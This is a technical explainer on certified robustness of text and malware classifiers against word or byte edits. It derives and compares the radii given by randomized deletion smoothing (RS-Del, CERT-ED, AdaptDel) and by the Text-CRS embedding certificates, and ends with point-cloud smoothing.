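RS-Del's certificate uses only p_A. It holds as long as the top class is sure to keep more than half the vote, which is all that a two-class task requires. With more classes, the remaining votes may be split among several rivals, and the top class can win with less than half. CERT-ED therefore adds an upper bound on the runner-up:

p_B′ ≤ p_del^(i−d) · p_B + 1 − p_del^(s+i).

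This upper bound counts all the runner-up's votes from the shared patterns, plus every copy of the edited text that contains a new word. The prediction is safe if the lower bound for the top class is above the upper bound for the runner-up.

Substitutions are the worst case for a given number of edits. A substitution takes an original word out of the common part and also brings in a new word, so it weakens both bounds through the loss of overlap. A certificate that holds for r substitutions therefore also holds for any mixture of r edits. Setting s = r and i = d = 0, the condition for safety is

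p_A − 1 + p_del^r > p_B + 1 − p_del^r.

Solving for r gives the CERT-ED radius, rounded down to a whole number:

r = ⌊log_{p_del}((2 + p_B − p_A)/2)⌋.

The base-0.9 logarithm of a number is the power to which 0.9 must be raised to give that number. If p_del = 0.9, p_A = 0.98 and p_B = 0.02, the number is (2 + 0.02 − 0.98)/2 = 0.52. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.531 and 0.9⁷ is 0.478, the radius is 6. After six substitutions, the top class has at least 51.1% of the vote and the runner-up at most 48.9%. After seven, the bounds are 45.8% and 54.2%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

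With the bounds of 0.892 and 0.108 from the earlier review example, the certified radius at the same deletion rate is 4.

The runner-up's share matters most when the vote is spread out. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, RS-Del must abstain because the top class has less than half the vote, but CERT-ED can still certify one edit at the same 90% deletion rate.

If the adversary can use only some of the operations, the same votes can support a larger radius. The table uses the worked example above and lists the operations as the adversary applies them to the original text. The last column gives the limit as p_A approaches 1.

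| Adversary's operations | Radius before rounding down | Example | Limit at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any set that includes substitution | log_{p_del}((2 + p_B − p_A)/2) | 6 | 6 |
| Insertion, with or without deletion | log_{p_del}(1/(1 + p_A − p_B)) | 6 | 6 |
| Deletion only | log_{p_del}(1 − p_A + p_B) | 30 | None |

Deletions are much easier to certify because they create no new copies. If the classifier assigns the same class to every possible copy of a text, it also assigns that class to every possible copy of any version with tokens deleted. In practice, sampling limits the number of deletions that can be certified. At a deletion rate of 90%, 4,000 sampled copies that all receive the same class support a certificate for at most 61 deletions.

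### The deletion rate sets a ceiling

If an adversary can substitute or insert tokens, the radius is limited even when the base classifier is always right. With p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, the formula gives log_{p_del}(1/2), the number of edits after which the overlap falls to one half.

A better proof would not remove this limit, because it comes from the mechanism itself. Suppose an adversary inserts r words that don't occur in the original. A copy contains none of them with probability p_del^r. When this probability is below one half, most copies contain at least one new word. A base classifier that gives every copy of the original text the same label could give a different label to every copy that contains a new word, and we could not tell this from its votes on the original.

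The table shows what different rates mean for a 200-word text in a two-class task.

| Deletion rate | Words left on average | Lowest p_A for one edit | Ceiling in edits | Lowest p_A for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.988 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.969 |
| 95% | 10 | 0.55 | 13 | 0.987 |
| 99% | 2 | 0.51 | 68 | 0.995 |

A higher deletion rate increases the largest radius that smoothing can certify and lowers the confidence needed to certify a small one. But it leaves the base classifier with less text, which makes that confidence harder to reach. At a rate of 50% or less, smoothing can't certify even a single edit, because at least half the copies would keep an inserted word.

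The tradeoff between certified radius and remaining input is easier to manage for computer files than for text, because files are longer. At a 99% deletion rate, a 200-word review shrinks to about two words, while a 200-kilobyte program still has about 2,000 bytes. At 99.5%, the largest possible certified radius is 138 byte edits. Being able to delete more of each file helps explain why radii are much larger in the malware experiments than in text, although editing one byte is also a much smaller change than editing one word.

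### Choosing the unit of editing

The proof treats tokens as indivisible, so it works for any unit the defender chooses. Deleting whole words gives a radius measured in words. A misspelled word then counts as one substitution, however many of its letters the adversary changed. Splitting "delights" into "de lights" counts as two edits, a substitution and an insertion. A defender who cares more about small typing changes could delete characters instead and get a radius measured in characters.

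For malware, Huang and colleagues also group bytes into chunks that match machine instructions. They find the instructions with a disassembler, a program that translates machine code into readable commands. Deleting by chunk removes or keeps each instruction whole, which avoids the partial instructions that deleting single bytes can leave behind.

A radius of r chunks covers changes to any r instructions, whatever their length in bytes. But the radius counts edits between the disassembled files, so changing one byte counts as several edits if it makes the disassembler divide the following bytes differently.

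### Unequal vote thresholds

Some mistakes can also matter more than others. Malware writers want their files to pass as harmless, but few people have a reason to make a harmless file look malicious. RS-Del can therefore set a different vote threshold for each class. For example, the smoothed classifier might call a file malicious if more than 5% of the copies are classified as malicious, and benign only if more than 95% are classified as benign.

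With two classes and a threshold t for the predicted class, the certificate holds until that class's share could fall to t. The radius becomes log_{p_del}(1 + t − p_A), again rounded down. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a 5% threshold for the malicious class raises the largest possible radius for malicious files from 138 bytes to 597 and lowers it for benign files from 138 bytes to 10.

Such a low threshold would cause many false alarms on its own. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues also adjust the base classifier to vote "malicious" less often, which keeps the false alarm rate at 0.5%.

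### Adapting the rate to the length of the text

A fixed deletion rate affects short and long texts very differently. At 90%, a 20-word message shrinks to two words on average, which may reveal little about its topic. A 1,000-word article shrinks to about 100 words, probably more than the classifier needs. The certified radius is at most six edits for both. A lower rate would make the message easier to classify, and a higher one would allow a larger radius for the article.

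AdaptDel makes the rate a function of the number of words m:

ψ(m) = max(p_lb, 1 − k/m).

Here p_lb is the lowest deletion rate allowed, and k is the average number of words that remain in a longer text. Huang and colleagues set k to the average text length times 1 − p_lb, rounded down, so that a text of average length gets about the same rate as under CERT-ED. IMDB film reviews average 231 words, so a minimum rate of 90% gives k = 23. A 100-word review has a rate of 90% and keeps about ten words. A 460-word review has a rate of 95%, and a 920-word review has a rate of 97.5%. Both keep about 23 words, but their ceilings rise to 13 and 27 edits.

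Without the minimum, the rate for reviews shorter than 46 words would fall below one half, and no certificate would be possible. The minimum preserves some robustness for short texts but makes them harder to classify. AdaptDel therefore mostly helps long texts.

Earlier researchers tried varying Gaussian noise from one input to the next. Some of their methods correct each new certificate using all the previous ones, so the result for an input can depend on which inputs came earlier. AdaptDel's rule for choosing the deletion rate is fixed in advance, so each certificate is independent of earlier inputs.

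### Why a varying rate needs a new proof

Inserting or deleting a word changes the length of a text and therefore its deletion rate. This breaks step 1 of the earlier proof, where the probability of every shared copy changed by the same factor.

The problem occurs, for example, in a text of three different words. If the rule keeps 1.2 words on average, the deletion rate is 60% for this text and rises to 70% when the adversary inserts a fourth word. The table gives the probability of each shared pattern before and after the insertion.

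| Words kept | Number of patterns | Probability of each before | Probability of each after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.240 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.144 | 0.103 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.019 | 0.30 |

The ratio would be 0.6 in every row if the deletion rate were fixed at 60%, but with a varying rate it depends on how many words the copy keeps. Before the edit, two of the one-word patterns have a combined probability of 0.288, the same as all three two-word patterns. After the edit, those two one-word patterns have a combined probability of 0.206, and the three two-word patterns have 0.132. So p_A alone is no longer enough to calculate how many votes remain, because that also depends on which patterns supplied them.

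The effect can be large in realistic texts. If an adversary adds ten words to a 460-word review and k is 23, the deletion rate rises only from 95% to about 95.1%, but this roughly halves the probability of a shared copy with 40 words relative to one with ten.

### The knapsack bound

Huang and colleagues solve this by assuming that the top class got its votes from the patterns whose probability falls most after the edit. They treat the search for this worst case as a knapsack problem. Each shared pattern is an item whose weight is its probability in the original text and whose value is its probability in the edited text. They choose patterns whose total weight accounts for all the votes that the top class is sure to have among the shared patterns, while making the total value as small as possible.

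The solution takes the patterns with the lowest ratios first. After an insertion, the deletion rate is the same or higher, so the bound starts with the copies that keep the most words. After a deletion, the rate is the same or lower, so the bound starts with the copies that keep the fewest. In the three-word example, a top class with p_A = 0.784 could have won every copy except the empty one. Those copies are in the last three rows of the table, and their probabilities add up to 0.460 after the edit, so the top class is sure to keep at least that share.

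This again uses the ranking idea behind the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Here the ranking is easy to compute because all patterns that keep the same number of words have the same ratio, and a binomial formula gives their combined probability.

The quota usually ends partway through a pattern, so the calculation rounds in the safe direction. The opposite calculation gives an upper bound on the runner-up by assuming its votes come from the patterns with the highest ratios. If the rate is constant, the lower bound matches the RS-Del bound, apart from a rounding term typically smaller than one in ten million.

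### The certification loop

The varying rate leaves no simple formula for the radius, so AdaptDel finds it by checking one radius after another:

1. Estimate a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B from random copies of the text. Each bound gets half of the permitted error probability.
2. Starting at r = 0, list every combination of substitutions, insertions and deletions that adds up to r.
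3. For each combination, calculate the new length, m + i − d, and the new deletion rate, and apply the two knapsack bounds.
4. If the top class stays ahead in every case, move on to r + 1. Otherwise, return the last radius that passed.

The loop can run without any edited text. The rate depends only on length, so the bounds require only the two lengths and the number of words in common, which follow from the number of edits of each kind. Checking a radius of 6 takes 28 combinations of edit counts, and a radius of 13 takes 105. The random copies need to be drawn only once. Implementers should follow the paper's text here, because the printed pseudocode returns the first radius that fails.

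The knapsack bounds would also hold for a rate that depends on the words themselves, such as a lower rate for texts with unusual vocabulary. But two texts of the same length could then have different rates, so the loop would have to check each edited text separately. Although each check would need only a formula and no new votes from the classifier, the number of texts quickly becomes too large to check as the radius grows.

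### Calibrating the rate in AdaptDel+

AdaptDel assumes that all long texts need about the same number of remaining words. AdaptDel+ instead sorts texts into bins by length and uses training data to choose a target number of remaining words, k_b, for each bin b. The deletion rate for a text of m words in that bin is then 1 − k_b/m.

The best targets are unknown while the base classifier is being trained, so Huang and colleagues train it on copies with random deletion rates between 70% and 99%. They then calibrate each bin separately:

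1. Draw a sample of training texts from the bin, usually 200.
2. For a candidate value of k_b, find the largest radius at which certified accuracy on the sample is still above a chosen minimum. They use 75% for most datasets and 40% for Yelp reviews, which have five classes.
3. Compare two candidates and discard the end of the range next to the worse one. If their radii are equal, the candidate with the higher certified accuracy wins.
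4. Repeat until the range is small, and use its midpoint.

This procedure, called golden section search, places the candidates so that each round cuts the range to about 62% of its previous size. It needs few trials, which matters because every trial requires certifying the whole sample. Calibration uses only 32 copies for each prediction and 256 for each certificate to save time.

The search works reliably only if, as k_b grows, performance rises to a single peak and then falls. Huang and colleagues say that this is approximately true, but random variation in the votes can lead the search to a wrong value. Some bins of longer texts end up with a lower target than bins of shorter ones. Adding one word may also change the rate noticeably if it moves a text into the next bin.

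Neither problem invalidates a certificate. The certification loop uses the actual rate for each length, on both sides of a boundary, and a poorly chosen target only lowers accuracy or reduces the radius.

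## Why embedding-space certificates miss nearby edits

Deletion smoothing gives a radius in edits. Text-CRS gives one radius for word order and another for the embeddings, so finding how many edits it covers requires a conversion. Huang and colleagues do this conversion in Appendix F of the CERT-ED paper and get a radius of zero for texts of more than two words, so they left Text-CRS out of their experiments. In AdaptDel, they state that embedding-space certificates typically cover no edits, citing only that appendix.

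### The two certified sets

The appendix first writes down what each Text-CRS certificate guarantees. Both certified sets consist of arrays of the form

π · (w + δ),

where w is the original array, δ is a change to its embeddings and π is a permutation of its rows. The displacement of the permutation is written ‖π‖₁. The two sets differ in how they limit δ:

- The deletion set C_D(w; r_R, r_D) contains the arrays with ‖π‖₁ < r_R and fewer than r_D changed rows.
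- The insertion set C_I(w; r_R, r_I) contains the arrays with ‖π‖₁ < r_R and ‖δ‖₂ < r_I, where ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

The limits r_R, r_D and r_I correspond to the radii RAD_R, RAD_D and RAD_I in Text-CRS.

The definition of C_D favors Text-CRS because it allows a changed row to become any vector, whereas the deletion theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers only rows that become padding. Any edit outside C_D is therefore also outside the smaller set that the theorem covers.

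### One edit moves every later word

Take a text that fills the array, so that it has n words and no padding, and delete the first r of them. Each of the remaining n − r words moves r places to the left, which adds up to r(n − r). The r emptied rows move from the front to the back. Each of them travels n − r places, which adds another r(n − r). The displacement is therefore

2r(n − r).

Inserting r words at the front gives the same figure. The first n − r old words each shift right by r places, and the last r drop out of the array. Text-CRS stores the new words in those last r rows, so each must move n − r places to reach the front.

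Propositions 5 and 6 of the appendix require the order radius r_R to be at least 2r(n − r). If r is more than half of n, the requirement is n²/2, because the displacement peaks when the adversary deletes or inserts n/2 words. But r_R equals λ(p_A − p_B), so it can't exceed λ, which the Text-CRS theorems set to n. The table compares this limit with the displacement from deleting a single word at the front.

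| Words in a full array | Displacement of one deletion at the front | Largest order radius (λ = n) | Largest order radius (λ = n/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 43 | 84 | 43 | 21.5 |
| 256 | 510 | 256 | 128 |

For texts of three or more words, the displacement exceeds the limit, and for long texts it is almost twice the limit. With the smaller value λ = n/2, which fits the proof and the experimental settings better, it is almost four times the limit. A better base classifier wouldn't help, since the limit already assumes a perfect one. In practice, the certificate doesn't cover the edit for two-word texts either, because sampling never establishes a lead of exactly 1, so the order radius stays just below the 2 that the edit requires.

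An insertion shifts the words after it, which is also why Hamming distance is unsuitable for insertions. Text-CRS doesn't count these shifts as embedding changes, but it does count them toward the displacement, so each shifted word uses up part of the order radius.

### Why no other representation helps

Propositions 5 and 6 state that large enough radii are sufficient for the certified set to contain the whole ball. Huang and colleagues then observe that the order radius can't be large enough and conclude that the edit distance radius is zero. This conclusion doesn't follow from the propositions alone, because a different combination of π and δ might produce the same edited array while moving fewer rows and changing more of them. At the extreme, the permutation could leave every row in place while δ rewrites the entire text.

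A short argument that isn't in the appendix closes this gap for deletion. Suppose the n words are all different and the adversary deletes the first. The edited array contains words 2 to n, followed by one row of padding. Let D be the number of rows that δ changes.

1. The first word no longer appears in the array, so its row must be one of the D changed rows.
2. Each of the other n − D rows keeps its word, and that word now has only one possible place, one position to the left of where it was.
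3. In any permutation, the moves to the left and to the right balance exactly. The unchanged rows move n − D places to the left in total, so the changed rows must move at least n − D places to the right.

The displacement is therefore at least 2(n − D). With one changed row, this bound is 2(n − 1), so the appendix's representation has the smallest displacement of any that changes one row. δ would have to change more than half the rows to bring the displacement below n.

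The Text-CRS deletion theorem doesn't allow this. It covers only rows that become padding, and the edited array has just one such row, so D must be 1. The generous definition in the appendix does allow it, but the radius r_D would have to be very large. For a text of 43 words, changing 22 rows would require p_A to be about a trillion times p_B, but even if all 100,000 copies agree, they support a ratio of only about 14,500. The generous definition could matter only for arrays of 16 rows or fewer, where it goes beyond what the Text-CRS theorem proves.

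Repeated words make little difference. If the first word occurs k times in the text, any of its k rows could become padding, but the other n − k words must still move one place to the left on average. The displacement is then at least 2(n − k). For a 43-word text that begins with "the" and contains it three times, the displacement is still at least 80.

This analysis uses the order radius as Zhang and colleagues state it and assumes that the text fills the array. An edit can require less displacement when the text is shorter and followed by padding, and a full shuffle may protect against more reordering than the formula indicates.

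### Which positions the certificate covers

Even when the covered radius is zero, the order radius can still include some edits. Deleting the word at position k leaves the words before it in place. The n − k words after it move one place each, and the emptied row moves n − k places to the end. The total displacement is therefore 2(n − k), which is small for edits near the end of a text.

The news articles in the Text-CRS experiments average 43 words. For a full array of that length and a lead p_A − p_B of 0.9, the order radius is 43 × 0.9 = 38.7 with λ = n and about 19.4 with λ = n/2.

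| Position of the deleted word | Displacement | Within 38.7 (λ = n) | Within 19.4 (λ = n/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | No | No |
| 12 | 62 | No | No |
| 23 | 40 | No | No |
| 24 | 38 | Yes | No |
| 33 | 20 | Yes | No |
| 34 | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| 43 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The order radius allows deletions at positions 24 to 43, or 34 to 43 with the smaller λ. More confidence barely extends this range, which begins at position 22, or 33 with the smaller λ, even if all 100,000 copies agree. For any length, the order radius allows deletions in at most about the last half of a full-length text, or the last quarter with the smaller λ.

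Inserting a new word at position k causes the same displacements, and an adversary can choose a position outside the covered range. BAE, for instance, inserts words next to the one that matters most to the classifier, which could easily be in the first half of a news article or review.

The example isolates the effect of word order, and the full deletion certificate is stricter. In a two-class task, a lead of 0.9 means that p_A is 0.95 and p_B is 0.05, a ratio of 19. The separate condition on the number of deleted words requires a ratio of at least 43 for this text, so Text-CRS would not certify a deletion at any position. With p_A at 0.978, the ratio is high enough, and the full certificate covers one deletion at any position from 23 to 43.

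### One word can move an embedding a long way

The second cause of failure concerns content. An adversary may insert any word in the vocabulary, including one whose embedding lies far from the row it replaces. Huang and colleagues write D⋆ for the largest distance between any two word embeddings. One inserted word can then change the array by a length of up to D⋆. With r inserted words, the squared changes add up across the rows, so the total length can reach

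√(r · D⋆²) = √r · D⋆.

Proposition 6 therefore requires an embedding radius r_I of at least √r · D⋆, in addition to the order radius. Covering four arbitrary insertions requires twice the embedding radius needed for one. Arbitrary substitutions require the same embedding radius as insertions, since replacing a word can also change its row by up to D⋆. They need no order radius, because they leave the other words in place.

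This condition is stricter than some texts require. In a full array, the inserted word replaces the last word, so the relevant distance for one insertion is from that last word to the farthest word in the vocabulary. D⋆ is the largest such distance over all possible last words.

### How large the embedding radius can be

The number of samples limits the embedding radius r_I. If all 100,000 sampled copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence. With p_B set to 1 − p_A, the Gaussian formula reduces to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), so the largest radius is about 3.8σ. The table gives this maximum for the noise levels that Zhang and colleagues used.

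| Model and embeddings | σ | Largest embedding radius |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, GloVe | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 0.3 | 1.14 |
| BERT | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| BERT | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| BERT | 1.5 | 5.7 |

Adding copies raises the ceiling very slowly. Doubling their number to 200,000 raises it to about 4.0σ, and reaching 7.6σ would take roughly 500 trillion unanimous copies.

### Is the largest distance really out of reach?

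According to the appendix, r_I/D⋆ is below 1 for the values that Zhang and colleagues report, so the certificate would not cover even one arbitrary insertion. But Text-CRS reports distances from each word to its nearest neighbors, which give only lower bounds on D⋆.

For GloVe, the claim is probably right. Zhang and colleagues give the cosine similarity of "good" and "admirable" as 0.223. If the vectors have length 1, the two words are about 1.25 apart, which exceeds the highest ceiling of 1.14. Longer vectors at the same angle would be farther apart. These two words are supposed to be synonyms, but an adversary who inserts words can choose any word in the vocabulary.

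For BERT, whether the distance between the farthest pair of words exceeds the highest ceiling of 5.7 depends on which measurements apply. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, about 47% of words' five closest neighbors are more than 2 away, as are about 89% of their 50 closest. If neighbors are that far apart, the farthest pair could well be more than 5.7 apart.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found much smaller distances in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*. They measured the word embeddings while investigating why sentence vectors built from BERT represent similarity of meaning poorly. The table shows their averages, with words grouped by frequency in Wikipedia.

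| Frequency rank of the words | Length of the embedding | Distance to the 3 nearest words | Distance to the 7 nearest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| Above 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.37 |

Two vectors of length 1.45 are at most 2.9 apart, when they point in opposite directions. BERT's word vectors occupy a narrow cone, so most pairs should be closer. The ceilings of 3.8 and 5.7 are therefore larger than the distance between typical rare words. If D⋆ were 2.9, then at σ = 1.5 a p_A of about 0.973 would give an embedding radius large enough to cover any single inserted word, and a unanimous vote would cover three. But these lengths are averages, and a few outlying words could make D⋆ much larger.

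The two sets of measurements almost certainly describe different vectors. Li and colleagues report an average distance of at most 1.34 to the five nearest words in every frequency group, while nearly half of the corresponding distances in Zhang and colleagues' Text-CRS paper exceed 2. BERT's embedding layer adds position information to each word vector and rescales the result, which would change the distances, so one paper may have measured before this step and the other after it. The choice of words may also matter. Zhang and colleagues used 65,713 words, about twice the size of BERT's vocabulary, so they must have combined word pieces for many of them.

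The claim that r_I/D⋆ is below 1 is therefore plausible for GloVe and unproven for BERT. Settling it would require measuring D⋆ at the exact point in the model where Text-CRS adds its noise. In the appendix's derivation, the conclusion about full-length texts holds whether or not the ratio is below 1, because the order radius is too small on its own.

The embedding distances affect how firm that conclusion is for insertion. As with deletion, rewriting more than half the rows instead of moving them might produce the adversary's text. The insertion certificate allows a row to become any other word, so the only constraint is the length of δ. In an array of 256 rows, at least 129 would have to change, and their typical change could be no larger than about 0.5 to stay within the highest ceiling of 5.7. That is less than the average distance from even the most common BERT words to their three nearest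 neighbors. In an array of 43 rows, only 22 would have to change, and the limit on their typical change would be about 1.2. If the smaller scale is the right one, an unusual text could stay within the certified set after some insertions at the front, though covering every possible insertion would be much harder.

### Mixed edits need a single classifier

Under edit distance, an adversary can combine substitutions, insertions and deletions. Even at radius 1, which allows only one edit, a certificate must cover every possible edit of each type.

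The operation-specific certificates in Text-CRS can't be combined to cover an edit-distance ball, because each belongs to a different smoothed classifier with its own noise and its own trained base classifier. If the substitution classifier is certified against a certain synonym and the insertion classifier against a certain new word, neither guarantee applies to a text that contains both changes, and no single classifier has both guarantees. The substitution certificate also covers only words on the synonym lists, so it leaves out most of the one-word substitutions in the ball.

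Zhang and colleagues assume that an adversary may combine operations, and they offer the insertion certificate as universal. Since every edit changes order, content or both, one classifier with one pair of radii can represent any combination. A substitution changes one row by the distance between the old and new words' vectors, and a deletion changes one row by the length of the deleted word's vector. A deletion combined with an insertion replaces the old word's row with the new word's and moves it to the new position.

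Combining operations can make an edit easier to cover. If the adversary deletes the word at position a and a new word ends up at position b, only the words in between shift, so the displacement is 2|a − b|. In the 43-word example with an order radius of 38.7, the certificate covers such edits anywhere in the text if the positions are at most 19 apart and the embedding change is also small enough. Deleting the first word and adding one at the end has a displacement of 84, which exceeds the radius.

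For several edits at once, Zhang and colleagues describe the size of the embedding change as the sum of the individual distances. Their theorem uses the Euclidean length of the combined change, which is smaller. For example, if four words with vectors of length 1 are deleted, the distances add up to 4, but the Euclidean length is 2. The certificate therefore covers more edits than their description implies.

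The universal certificate solves the problem of mixed edits, but the other two remain. The ball of radius 1 still includes deleting the first word, and in a full-length text the order radius is still too small to cover that deletion. The certificate would do better against an adversary who can only substitute words, because substitutions require no displacement. It then covers any r substitutions whenever r_I is greater than √r · D⋆. If D⋆ for BERT were 2.9, a unanimous vote at σ = 1.5 would cover any three substitutions, but if D⋆ were above 5.7, the same vote would not cover even one.

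### Certified arrays that are not texts

The certified sets also contain many arrays that no adversary could submit. Huang and colleagues point out that the deletion set includes arrays with padding in the middle, although real texts have padding only at the end. The insertion set includes every sufficiently small change to the embeddings, and almost none of the resulting arrays correspond to a text.

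Some of the real texts in these sets are far from the original. In the 43-word example, an order radius of 38.7 allows the adversary to swap 19 separate pairs of neighboring words, for a displacement of 38. If the words are all different, the resulting text is at least 20 edits from the original. The same radius excludes deleting the first word, which takes one edit.

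## Whether the gap lies in the noise or in the proof

The calculation that gives Text-CRS a covered radius of zero takes the order radius as stated and assumes that the text fills its array. Relaxing either assumption changes the result, because shorter texts need less displacement and a full shuffle protects against every reordering. The rest of the gap comes from the noise that each mechanism applies to the words.

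### Short texts in a long array

The Text-CRS arrays have 256 rows, while the news articles in the experiments average 43 words. In Zhang and colleagues' description, an adversary who deletes the first word of a 43-word article moves the emptied row past all the padding to the end of the array, for a total displacement of 510. But padding rows are identical, so the classifier receives the same array if the emptied row stops just behind the last real word. The other 42 words then move one place each and the emptied row moves 42 places, for a total of 84. For a text of m words, deleting the first word gives a displacement of 2(m − 1).

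With a lead p_A − p_B of 0.9, the order radius is about 230 if λ = n and about 115 if λ = n/2. The table applies both limits to the average text length in each dataset.

| Dataset | Average words | Displacement of deleting the first word | Within 230 (λ = n) | Within 115 (λ = n/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 | 84 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 81 | 160 | Yes | No |
| IMDB | 215 | 428 | No | No |

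Inserting a word at the front of a text with free padding produces a displacement of 2m, or 86 for the news article. Deleting the article's first two words produces a displacement of 164, which is within only the larger radius.

The separate condition on the number of deleted words still applies. If it counts only real words, it requires a p_A of about 0.978 for this article. At that level, the deletion certificate covers the loss of any single word, so its radius is 1 against an adversary who can only delete words.

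This exception depends on the shuffle including the padding rows. Text-CRS doesn't say so explicitly, but its definitions imply it. The program first pads every text to length n, the permutation matrix has n rows, and a full shuffle reorders all of them. Zhang and colleagues also use a shuffle length of 256 in their code instructions for Amazon reviews, which average 81 words. If the program shuffled only the real words, λ would be at most m, and the exception would disappear.

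### A full shuffle removes word order

The proof of Theorem 4 in Text-CRS relies on a full shuffle erasing the starting order. Exactly one shuffle leads from any starting order to each final order, and all n! shuffles are equally likely, so p_A and p_B are the same for every reordering. Two orders can still receive different vote counts, but only because of random sampling.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless keep the order radius as a condition for insertion and deletion. Huang and colleagues adopt the same condition in their appendix, although they too describe the shuffle as uniformly random.

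Neither paper concludes that the order condition is unnecessary. The condition is valid but much too strict. In an array of 256 rows, the largest possible displacement is 32,768, but the formula certifies a displacement of at most 256. If a full shuffle certifies a text at all, it certifies every order of that text.

The argument requires rows that contain no information about their original position. The LSTM meets this requirement because its GloVe vectors depend only on the word. BERT adds position information to its word vectors, so the shuffle has to come before that information is added. Otherwise, an insertion at the front would slightly change the vector of every later word, and the separation of order from content in Text-CRS would fail too.

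### A deletion certificate from the same noise

Once order no longer matters, the random padding in Text-CRS gives the same guarantee as random deletion. CERT-ED's mechanism would delete each word with probability p. Its base classifier could then pad the shortened text to n rows, shuffle all the rows and pass them to the Text-CRS base classifier, which would receive the surviving words and the padding in random order.

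The Text-CRS deletion mechanism produces exactly the same copies by padding over each word with probability p and then shuffling, so the two smoothed classifiers have the same p_A and p_B for every text that fits in the array. CERT-ED's theorem holds for any base classifier, so its radius formula applies to the existing Text-CRS deletion classifier, with p as the deletion rate.

This combines published results in a way neither paper does. It applies a different formula to the same votes and requires no new noise or retraining.

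In a full array, an inserted word pushes out the last word. If the text is longer than the array, a deletion pulls in a word the program had cut off. Each of these edits replaces one row, so it counts as at most one substitution. CERT-ED's radius already allows for substitutions, so it still holds for these edits.

Applying CERT-ED's formula also shows where the noise itself is too weak. Text-CRS pads words with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. At 0.3 and 0.5, as at any deletion rate of 50% or less, no proof that relies only on the votes can certify even one arbitrary edit. At 0.7, such a proof can certify one edit in a two-class task if p_A is above 0.80, but never two. The table also shows how many deletions the formula for a deletion-only adversary certifies.

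| Probability of padding a word | Most arbitrary edits | Deletions at p_A = 0.95 | Deletions after 100,000 unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 6 | 24 |

The original Text-CRS theorem certifies no deletions for a 43-word text when p_A is 0.95, and three when the vote is unanimous. Most of the gap for deletions therefore comes from the proof. For arbitrary edits, the proof and the noise level both contribute, and a higher padding probability would raise the limit, as a higher deletion rate does in CERT-ED.

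The shuffled classifier covers some texts that CERT-ED may not. Moving a word from the beginning to the end counts as two edits under edit distance, but it does not change the shuffled classifier's output.

### Gaussian noise still depends on the word

The insertion classifier also shuffles every row, so it needs no order radius either. But its Gaussian noise never removes a word completely, so the certificate has to cover the distance between the new word's vector and the vector it replaces.

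If the array has free padding, the new word replaces a row of zeros, and this distance is the length of the word's vector. That is a weaker requirement than D⋆, the largest distance between any two words. In the BERT measurements by Li, Zhou and colleagues, the vectors of rare words have an average length of 1.45. At σ = 1.5, covering one insertion of that length requires a p_A of about 0.83, and a unanimous vote covers 15 such insertions. The distances that Zhang and colleagues report suggest longer vectors, which would raise the required p_A and reduce the number of insertions covered. Covering every possible insertion requires using the length of the longest vector in the vocabulary, rather than the average length. Substitutions, and insertions into a full array, may still require D⋆.

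With random padding, by contrast, every new word costs the same, because the mechanism removes each one with the same probability.

A better proof might help the Gaussian classifier too. The classifier ignores row order, so a certificate for one array also covers every reordering of the arrays within its radius. The relevant distance between two arrays is therefore the smallest over all ways of pairing their rows. The Gaussian formula is also slightly conservative, because its worst case is a classifier that depends on which row changed, and the shuffle hides that information. Neither Text-CRS nor CERT-ED calculates how much a proof using this fact would improve the certificate.

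### The price of ignoring order

A classifier that ignores order must give the same class to "the film was good, not bad" and "the film was bad, not good", because they contain the same words, so it will get one of them wrong. A certificate for either text guarantees the same answer for the other.

On the Text-CRS datasets, this limitation reduces accuracy only slightly. The table compares ordinary classifiers with ones that Zhang and colleagues trained on fully shuffled texts. The last column gives the share of 500 test texts classified correctly and certified with a full shuffle. These certificates hold for every word order, by the invariance argument.

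| Data and model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after training on shuffled texts | Certified accuracy with a full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, LSTM | 91.8% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| AG News, BERT | 93.7% | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Amazon, LSTM | 89.8% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Amazon, BERT | 94.4% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 86.2% | 86.1% | 83.4% |
| IMDB, BERT | 91.5% | 92.0% | 91.8% |

Training on shuffled texts lowers accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points on average. The loss would probably be larger for tasks that depend more on word order, such as deciding whether one passage contradicts another.

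Deletion smoothing keeps the surviving words in order, but a high deletion rate leaves little of the original phrasing. At a 90% rate, two neighboring words both survive in 1% of copies, so a copy of a 200-word review contains, on average, about two of its 199 neighboring pairs.

### Point clouds, where there is no order

The points in a point cloud, such as a laser scan of an object's surface, have no order. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) smooths a point-cloud classifier by taking a majority vote over its predictions on random subsets of k points. Its certificate covers points that an adversary adds, deletes or modifies.

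For modified points, it has the same form as CERT-ED's certificate for substitutions. If the cloud has M points and the adversary changes r of them, a random subset misses all the changed points with probability C(M − r, k)/C(M, k). The prediction is safe if

C(M − r, k)/C(M, k) > 1 − (p_A − p_B)/2.

CERT-ED has p_del^r on both sides. The experiments use 2,048 points and subsets of 16, which makes the limit 86 modified points.

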